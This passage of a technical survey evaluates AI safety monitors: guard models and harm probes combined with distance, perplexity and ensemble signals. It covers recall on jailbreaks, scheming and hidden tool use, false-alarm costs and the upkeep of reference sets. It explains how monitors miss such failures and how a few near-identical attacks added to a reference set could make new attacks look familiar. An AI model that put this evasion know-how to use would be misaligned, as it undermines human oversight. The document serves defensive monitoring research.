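An ensemble of five guard models did worse than a single guard model, although with Qwen2.5-7B it did slightly better, at 33.5% against 32.0%. Feng and colleagues found that the five models' outputs were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single model. They used the maximum of the five scores, which is also higher for safe conversations, so the threshold had to be raised to keep false positives at 1%. MOOD did not test the variance of the scores, but it would probably have been small because the models were so similar.

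The researchers also asked a model trained to follow instructions how certain it was that each conversation was acceptable. Adding this stated uncertainty to the Gemma 2 9B guard model raised average recall to 41.2%, a smaller gain than distance gave. With the smallest Qwen model, it lowered recall by a percentage point.

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B in two dimensions to find out why distance helped with some failures more than others. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, which the researchers call the safe-unsafe axis, with safe conversations towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along this axis, while the two tool-deception sets and the insecure code lay far from it. Distance produced the largest relative gains on the sets far from the axis, as we would expect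 if it detects activations unlike the familiar ones.

In absolute terms, however, the gains on those sets were the smallest:

| Test set, Qwen2.5-32B | Guard model | Guard + distance | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 32.0% | 54.2% | 22.2 |
| Scheming | 24.8% | 43.4% | 18.6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 55.7% | 62.2% | 6.5 |
| Controlling | 86.3% | 92.5% | 6.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
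| Missing tools | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.0 |
| Hidden tool use | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |

Any increase from zero is infinite in relative terms, even when the monitor still misses almost everything. The axis may explain which activations look unusual on the plot, but looking unusual was not enough to trigger a flag. The guard model may have scored these conversations as so clearly safe that the added distance could not outweigh its score. Another possible reason, which Feng and colleagues mention, is that the guard model's activations carry little information about distinctions its training did not require.

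Larger models did better, though less consistently than the headline result suggests. These are the published averages, again including the familiar unsafe conversations:

| Base model | Guard model | Guard + distance | Guard + distance + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
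| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

With Qwen, the smallest guard model plus both detectors slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times larger. This result relies on perplexity, which needs a second language model of the same size, but the two models together still require far less computation than the large one. With Gemma, the smallest guard model plus both detectors did worse than the 9-billion-parameter guard model alone, and adding both detectors at 27 billion parameters gained only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings at every size, and suspect that the largest Gemma models were poorly trained as a result.

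### Broader training data as an alternative

A developer could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding the MOOD test sets to the training data. For each failure, they compared two ways of training on the other six. The "union" option used six guard models, each trained with one of those failures added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The "all-but-one" option used a single guard model trained with all six added. Both options can benefit when two test sets are similar, so a clear advantage for the single model would suggest that the diversity of the training failures itself improves generalisation.

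With Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught 82% of scheming conversations, and the union caught 58%. For hidden tool use, the figures were 41% and 24%. The two were closer on the other five failures, and the union was ahead on three of them. The researchers concluded that diversity helps with some new failures but that developers should not rely on it alone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, which may flag only 1% of familiar safe conversations. Each of the six guard models in the union may flag a different 1%, so together they could flag up to 6%. The single model's recall on the held-out failure averaged 51.8% over the seven failures, compared with 39.2% for distance and perplexity with the original training data. Some of this advantage comes from similar test sets, especially the two on tool deception, and a developer cannot add examples of a failure that nobody has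 foreseen. But when related examples exist, training on them appears to help more than measuring distance. Neither approach helped much with insecure code, where the single model's recall was 1.9%.

### Catching harm is not the same as predicting errors

MOOD measures how much harm a monitor catches. All seven sets of unseen failures are entirely unsafe, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar conversation would score 100% on them even if it couldn't tell the guard model's right decisions from its wrong ones. The limit on false positives applies only to familiar conversations, and the monitor that used distance flagged nearly all of a set of harmless conversations in Swahili. The Gaussian was fitted only to safe conversations, so part of the gain may come from detecting harm rather than unfamiliarity.

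Six of the seven failures concern the assistant's behaviour, whereas a harm probe scores the user's request. Jailbreaks are the closest match, and distance raised recall on them by 18.4 points. But that gain came from the fine-tuned guard model's activations. With activations from the original pretrained model, which are closer to what a harm probe reads, jailbreak recall rose by only 4 to 7 points.

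### Direct tests on images

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) evaluated 16 signals on detecting unfamiliar images and on detecting wrong diagnoses. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, and used images with rulers or annotations as the unfamiliar inputs. The table shows AUROC for one of the two network designs, averaged over five training runs.

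| Signal | Rulers: unfamiliar images | Rulers: errors | Annotations: unfamiliar images | Annotations: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Confidence of an ensemble | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.702 | 0.571 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

Distance was much better at detecting unfamiliar images, while confidence was better at detecting errors. The gap on errors was small for rulers and large for annotations, where distance was barely better than guessing. The ensemble matched a single network's confidence almost exactly. No signal in the table detected errors well, since even the best ranked a wrong diagnosis above a right one only about two-thirds of the time.

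The researchers measured distance at an early layer, where rulers and annotations are easiest to detect, but they report the same pattern at other layers. They also edited the rulers and annotations out of all 478 unfamiliar images and compared the diagnoses. The rulers and annotations sometimes made a network more confident, and some diagnoses were correct only with them in the image. Error detection counts such a diagnosis as correct, even though the network may fail on similar images without a ruler or annotation. A harm probe that flags attacks because they begin with "How to" would also be scored as correct for the wrong reason.

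Rejecting only low-confidence images improved accuracy but hardly changed the share of unfamiliar images among those kept. Rejecting only images far from the training data removed many unfamiliar ones but could leave the remaining diagnoses less accurate than before. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both filters, although this rejects more images.

But combining signals does not always help. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and it misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The distance signal compared each image's features with the average for its predicted category, scaling each feature by its usual spread but ignoring correlations between features. A logistic regression, trained on 1,000 labelled images to predict the network's errors, combined distance with confidence and entropy.

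| Signal | AUROC for errors | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted images | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Adding distance worsened the ranking most among the images that the system trusted most. Gogulapati suggests that confident decisions have nearly identical confidence values, so a noisy distance term can easily change their order. The weaker ranking also made it harder to certify a low error rate. With 250 labelled images, the confidence threshold could be certified to keep errors below 5% while accepting 71% of test images, but neither distance nor the three-signal combination could be certified.

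These results come from one training run with a simple version of distance, and they cover only errors on familiar images, where supporters of distance would expect confidence to do well. They do not show whether distance would catch more errors after a shift.

### Direct tests on text

The direct test closest to harm detection is on toxicity classifiers. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ELECTRA and BERT, each with 110 million parameters, on eight datasets, five of which concerned toxic or hateful text. They measured the area under the curve of error against coverage, where lower is better. Its size depends on the dataset, and only figures for the same dataset and model are comparable.

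| Dataset | ELECTRA, confidence | ELECTRA, distance | BERT, confidence | BERT, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27 | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| ToxiGen | 71 | 66 | 76 | 74 |
| Jigsaw | 112 | 101 | 73 | 94 |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 | 897 | 933 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 441 | 426 |

Distance did better in six of the ten comparisons, but its advantage was clearly larger than the variation between training runs only on ParaDetox. It did worse on Twitter, whose test set consists of posts that human annotators disagreed about. Many errors there probably come from ambiguous posts, which can closely resemble the training data.

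The results suggest that distance does better when the test data differ less from the training data, the opposite of what one might expect. The researchers trained a classifier to tell training texts from test texts by their ELECTRA features. On the four of eight datasets where it could hardly do so, distance beat confidence in six of eight comparisons. On the other four, distance won only two of eight. It did particularly badly on Amazon reviews, where the training and test sets were easiest to tell apart. The classifier's success also depends on the relative sizes of the two sets, so this is only suggestive evidence about shift.

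Vazhentsev and colleagues then combined the two signals. If a text lies close to the training data, their method ranks it by confidence alone. Otherwise, it uses a weighted average of the text's rank by confidence and its rank by distance, with weights chosen on labelled validation data. With each model, this combination did better than either signal alone on six of the eight datasets. It also avoids one weakness of the combination in *ShiftGuard*, because distance cannot reorder confident decisions on familiar inputs.

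On ImplicitHate and Amazon reviews, only an ensemble clearly beat a single ELECTRA model's confidence. The ensemble increased computation by 400%, compared with less than 5% for the hybrid. An ensemble of linear probes may not reproduce this result, because linear probes trained from different seeds differ so little.

In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tested a larger shift. They trained a multilingual version of BERT to tell simple sentences from complex ones, then applied it to other text sources and languages. The average F1 fell from 0.83 to about 0.68. On familiar text, rejecting the 10% of sentences with the lowest confidence raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85, and Mahalanobis distance was among the most consistent signals. On the new text, rejecting uncertain sentences helped less. Results for distance varied widely between languages, and rejecting distant sentences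 sometimes lowered F1.

Monte Carlo dropout held up better. It runs the same classifier many times, randomly switching off part of the network each time, and uses the average or spread of the results. A linear probe could do this by randomly dropping activations, but the signal would have a blind spot. If each activation is dropped with probability p and the rest are scaled up to compensate, the variance of w·x + b is

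p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Dropping an activation with zero weight doesn't change the probe's score, however unusual the activation's value. In the running example with w = (4, 0), the strange request at (0, 10) and the ordinary request at (0, 0) therefore both have zero variance under dropout. Dropout inside a fine-tuned network can affect many more features, so its success there is weak evidence that it works for linear probes.

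The method in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) is closer to a probe in design, because it adds a new final layer to a pretrained language model. It combines an input's closeness to the decision boundary, its distance from the training set, and how many of its nearest training examples the classifier got right. On tasks other than harm detection, the paper reports better results under distribution shift than other methods that adjust a trained classifier's confidence.

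### The missing experiment on harm probes

A search of research preprints found no study that compares how well confidence, distance and disagreement find a harm probe's errors on unfamiliar requests. The search did not cover forums or company reports, which may contain such results. Liu and colleagues showed that a linear safety probe makes more errors near its threshold, but they did not test distance or disagreement. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) studies when safety probes should abstain, but the question there is whether a probe for a whole concept will still work on another language model, not whether its score on one request is right. The correctness models of Faulkner and colleagues did predict errors on unseen datasets, but guard models made those errors, not probes.

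The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, and storing 4,096 activations for each takes less than a gigabyte at 16-bit precision. The main difficulty is choosing the test data. Suppose the unfamiliar requests are 500 harmful ones from HarmBench and 500 harmless ones from Dolly. One of Wang and colleagues' probes had 29% recall on HarmBench and a 14% false positive rate on Dolly. At those rates it would make 355 errors on the first set and 70 on the second. A signal that only distinguished the two datasets would have an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting errors, even though it could not tell right decisions from wrong ones within either dataset.

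The harmful and harmless test requests should therefore come from the same sources. The matched pairs that Schwarz built would meet this need. A suitable experiment would have four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on frozen activations, leaving out one group of datasets at a time. Set its threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless requests.
2. Apply it to familiar requests, to the datasets left out and to the matched pairs, and record which decisions are wrong.
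3. Compute every signal for every request. These should include closeness to the threshold, distance from all the training examples, distance from the harmless ones alone, the spread of an ensemble's outputs, the variance of a Bayesian probe and the estimate of a correctness model.
4. Measure how well each signal ranks errors, separately for requests that the probe flagged and requests that it passed. Then calculate how many misses an operator would catch by deferring 5% of passed requests, with the test data weighted so that harm is as rare as in live traffic.

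Separating flagged from passed requests matters because an operator uses a signal differently for each. Every error among passed requests is a missed attack, so a signal that finds errors there is acting as a second harm detector. Including both distances would show whether the signal finds these misses because the requests are unfamiliar or only because they are harmful. If it is only responding to harm, the operator should compare it with other harm detectors that need similar compute.

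The experiment also needs many held-out datasets, because results for harm probes vary from one dataset to the next by much more than chance alone would produce. With 355 misses and 430 correct passes, chance would give an AUROC a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to reveal a large difference between signals. To account for the variation between datasets, confidence intervals should treat whole datasets as the units, and keep the two requests in each matched pair together, as Schwarz did.

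Operators would have good reason to add distance or disagreement to a cascade if, on most of the held-out datasets, it found misses that closeness to the threshold did not. If it only repeated the information in the score, they would do better to use the same number of deferrals on the requests with the most suspicious scores.

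## What flagging costs when most unfamiliar traffic is harmless

Supporters and critics of distance signals also disagree about whether it is practical for an operator to act on the flags. Most requests unlike a probe's training data are harmless, such as questions in a new language or documents in a new format. A signal that responds to unfamiliarity will flag many of these along with any unfamiliar attacks.

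### The Swahili test

MOOD, the benchmark that combines guard models with detectors of unfamiliar inputs, includes one set of harmless but unfamiliar conversations. Feng and colleagues took 500 safe conversations from the same source as the training data and machine-translated them into Swahili, so only the language was new. Each monitor in the table used Gemma 2 9B and a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

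| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + distance, with 20 Swahili conversations in the reference set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

With the original reference set, distance made the monitor unusable for anyone writing in Swahili. Perplexity raised recall by 4.3 points, compared with 6 for distance, and caused about a ninth as many false alarms. But adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set removed most of distance's false alarms and left average recall unchanged. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can very easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. They add that some false alarms may be worth accepting to catch catastrophic failures.

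The formula for Mahalanobis distance helps explain why so few examples can be enough. Suppose a new group of inputs lies at distance D from the reference mean, and the operator adds examples from it until they make up a share f of the reference set. The additions pull the mean towards the group and increase the variance in its direction. If the new examples all lie at one point, the group's new distance is given by

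D_new² = (1 − f)D² / (1 + fD²)

In the running example, the strange request at (0, 10) is at distance 10 from the benign mean. Adding 20 examples at that point to a reference set of 1,000 benign requests reduces the distance to 5.8, and adding 200 reduces it to 2.2. The square of the new distance, D_new², cannot exceed the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones, however far away the new examples were at first. With 1,000 old examples and 20 new ones, the distance is at most 7.1.

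### One language and many kinds of novelty

Swahili may have been an easy case. The formula assumes that the new examples lie close together, and conversations from one source, machine-translated into one language, probably do. Unfamiliar live traffic is more varied. One customer pastes in legal contracts, another sends server logs, and a third writes in a mixture of two languages. Each kind of input needs its own examples, which the operator can collect only after it appears and someone has examined the flags. The Swahili test did not measure how often new kinds of input appear.

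Experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggest that variety makes detection harder. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions accurately when the prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from Alice prompts and had to pick out Bob prompts. The researchers then replaced each name with a varied set of names and tested the detectors on names absent from the reference data. Their earlier detection method did significantly worse on some datasets. Among methods that score each input separately, Mahalanobis distance had the best average AUROC, 0.87. It reached at least 0.988 on seven of the ten datasets but only 0.57 on one that tested logical inference.

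This is indirect evidence about false alarms, because the detectors were looking for a change in how the model answered rather than for harm, and the names that marked unreliable behaviour also became more varied. Still, the new names were the kind of harmless variation a detector should ignore.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested detectors that are closer to a harm probe. The detectors read the activations of six language models at the end of each reply and were trained only on safe examples. The main method groups these examples into clusters and measures an input's distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. The researchers drew on about 206,000 safe examples from many sources, then tested the detectors on two harmless collections they had left out, one of everyday sentence-completion problems and one of requests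 to a helpful assistant.

False positive rates on these new collections ranged from 12% to 92%, even though the reference set was large and varied. When the researchers mixed familiar and new harmless examples, the main method's AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so on those models it ranked a harmless example as more anomalous than a harmful one more than half the time.

As in the Swahili test, a small number of labels fixed most of the problem. Chen and colleagues used labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones to rescale the distances within each cluster, which cut false positive rates to at most 4.1%. The correction worked because harmful examples and new harmless ones mostly fell into different clusters. However, the labeled harmless examples came from the same two collections as the harmless test examples, so the result does not show that the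 correction would work on a third. On LLaMA3-8B, 1% of the harmful examples was also still at least 600, because one cluster alone contained 60,372.

Monitors without a distance signal can have this problem too, so the guard model's perfect result on Swahili may not be typical. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested classifiers that detect prompt injection, which is when an attacker plants instructions in a model's input. Adding an instruction-like prefix to harmless inputs raised a fine-tuned DeBERTa model's false positive rate to 92%, and wrapping the inputs in JSON raised it to 72%. When the topic changed to code, a different classifier missed most attacks but raised few false alarms. An operator should therefore measure how many false alarms a trust signal adds to those the monitor already raises.

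### A day of invented traffic

False alarms matter more when unfamiliar requests are common and harm is rare. The following example uses invented traffic figures and takes its rates for unfamiliar requests from the Swahili test. A service receives a million requests a day, of which 5% are harmless but unfamiliar. The monitor flags 1% of all other requests. Without a trust signal, the probe misses 100 harmful requests a day.

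| Share of unfamiliar harmless requests flagged | Flags on unfamiliar requests | Flags on other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4% (distance) | 49,200 | 9,500 | 58,700 |
| 10.9% (perplexity) | 5,450 | 9,500 | 14,950 |
| 7.6% (distance, after the additions) | 3,800 | 9,500 | 13,300 |

The guard model would raise the 9,500 flags even without the distance signal. The distance signal adds another 49,200 flags a day at first, and 3,800 a day after the operator updates the reference set.

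Even if the signal caught all 100 missed attacks, the operator would have to handle 587 flags per caught attack before the update and 133 after it. A more realistic signal would catch fewer. In MOOD, distance reduced the guard model's misses on jailbreaks by about a third. If distance caught 33 of the 100 attacks here, the operator would have to handle about 1,780 flags per caught attack before the update and about 400 after it.

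The 5% share is a guess, and the total number of flags depends heavily on it. In the ShareChat collection of public conversations, 38% were not in English, so a probe trained only on English could face far more unfamiliar traffic. If 20% of requests were harmless but unfamiliar, flagging by distance would produce about 205,000 flags a day before any additions.

The 1% rate may not hold on live traffic either. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state, warns that a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts can produce a very different false positive rate on real users' requests. If the true rate were 3%, flags on the other requests would rise from 9,500 to 28,500.

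Some users can also get far more false alarms than the average. Chen and colleagues examined a threshold that flagged 5% of all familiar safe examples on LLaMA3-8B. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, 71 had no false alarms, but in seven the threshold flagged more than half of the safe examples. If clusters correspond to topics or languages, a few groups of users would get most of the false alarms.

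### Blocking, deferring and reviewing

Feng and colleagues suggest that the system could respond to a flag by blocking the response or reporting the conversation to the developer. Blocking stops every attack that the signal catches, without relying on another classifier. But in the example it would also refuse 58,700 harmless requests a day, or 5.9% of traffic, including nearly every request in the unfamiliar group. Updating the reference set would reduce this to 13,300. By comparison, Anthropic's two-stage system would have refused about 500 requests per million. Blocking on unfamiliarity therefore makes sense only where a missed attack would be catastrophic or legitimate requests are all very similar, as in a tool that only answers questions about one company's products.

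Deferring flagged requests to a stronger classifier is much more practical than refusing them. It would mean rechecking 58,700 requests, or 5.9% of traffic, close to the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated. If the stronger classifier wrongly flagged 1% of these requests, users would see 587 mistaken refusals instead of 58,700. The main drawback is that rechecking uses computing time the operator could have spent on requests with suspicious scores. The stronger classifier may also do badly on unfamiliar inputs. If it recognised 80% of the 33 attacks, the system would stop about 26, but if it had never learned to recognise harm in Swahili, deferring Swahili requests might achieve little.

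Human review can find errors that both classifiers share, but it cannot cover every flag. At one minute per request, reviewing 58,700 flags a day would take about 122 people working eight hours each, and reviewing 13,300 would take 28. If the operator instead reviewed a random 500 flags a day, the sample would include one of the caught attacks about every four days before the update and slightly more than one a day after it. Reviewing after the fact also does not stop the attack.

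Reviewing a small sample works much better for finding large groups of harmless requests. Before the update, about 84% of flags in the example come from unfamiliar harmless requests, so a reviewer who read 20 flags would expect to see about 17 such requests. If most of those were in Swahili, the cause would be obvious. Tests on whole streams of traffic can indicate when to review more, although their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across the classifiers in Leong's main experiment.

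Chen and colleagues warn of another response to too many false alarms, which is to loosen the threshold. This reduces the workload immediately but makes the monitor miss more harm. They advise against using their kind of detector alone, and note that without a correction for harmless novelty, it could leave a service less safe than a well-calibrated harm classifier would on stable traffic.

### Keeping the reference set up to date

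Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, describe a routine that uses human review to keep a detector of unfamiliar inputs up to date. They tested it on images. The routine has four steps:

1. A person labels every flagged input as familiar or unfamiliar.
2. The person also labels a random share p of the inputs that the detector did not flag.
3. The system estimates the proportion of unfamiliar inputs that pass without a flag. Each one found in the random sample counts 1/p times, to represent those that nobody checked.
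4. The system adjusts the threshold to keep this proportion below a limit, such as 5%, with a margin for sampling error. It also retrains the detector when enough new unfamiliar examples have accumulated.

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier version of this approach that adapts the threshold. For *ASAT*, Yamada and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the proportion stays below the limit as long as the mix of unfamiliar inputs does not change. If the mix changes, the proportion may exceed the limit until the system adapts.

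The random sample is the most useful part of the routine for a harm probe, because a team that reviews only flagged requests never learns what the signal misses. But the sample works poorly when harm is rare. In the invented example, there are 67 missed attacks among about 941,000 unflagged requests. Labelling 1% of those requests takes about 9,400 labels a day, and on about half of all days the sample contains no attacks. The estimated number of missed attacks is 0 on those days and 100 on a day when the sample contains one.

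Adding reviewed harmless requests to the reference set reduces false alarms, but it also weakens the warning for harmful requests that resemble them. In the running example, the probe gives a harmful request at (0.3, 10) a score of 0.31 and misses it because the threshold is 0.5. The request's distance from the benign mean falls from about 10 to 5.8 after the operator adds 20 harmless examples at (0, 10).

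MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall in the Swahili test applies only to the original failures. The guard model raised no false alarms, which may be because it can distinguish safe conversations from harmful ones in Swahili, or because it labels everything in Swahili as safe. In the second case, adding Swahili to the reference set removes the only warning that the guard model cannot judge such conversations.

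An operator can check this by translating known harmful requests into Swahili and measuring the probe's recall on them. If recall is low, the operator should retrain the probe on harmful and harmless Swahili requests before adding such requests to the reference set. That order keeps Swahili requests flagged as unfamiliar until the probe has been trained on them.

Adding flagged requests without reviewing them is riskier. In the invented example, 1,000 randomly chosen flags would contain an average of only 0.6 attacks before the update, but attacks often arrive in batches that share a template. If 20 conversations can make a language look familiar, 20 similar attacks might do the same for a new kind of attack. A nearest-neighbour signal can be even easier to contaminate. If it measures distance to the fifth-closest example, five near-identical attacks in the reference set are enough to make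 the next copy look familiar.

Contamination may partly explain why Ganguly and colleagues reported a chance-level result on hh-rlhf, but the safe and harmful replies in that dataset were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their embeddings. A determined adversary may also be able to make harmful inputs look familiar.

Operators can limit the damage by grouping flagged requests into clusters, reviewing some from each cluster, and capping how many they add to the reference set at once. They should also reset the threshold after each update, because the additions change every request's distance from the set. They can then run a stored set of known attacks through the new version. If it flags fewer than before, they can restore the previous reference set while someone examines the additions.
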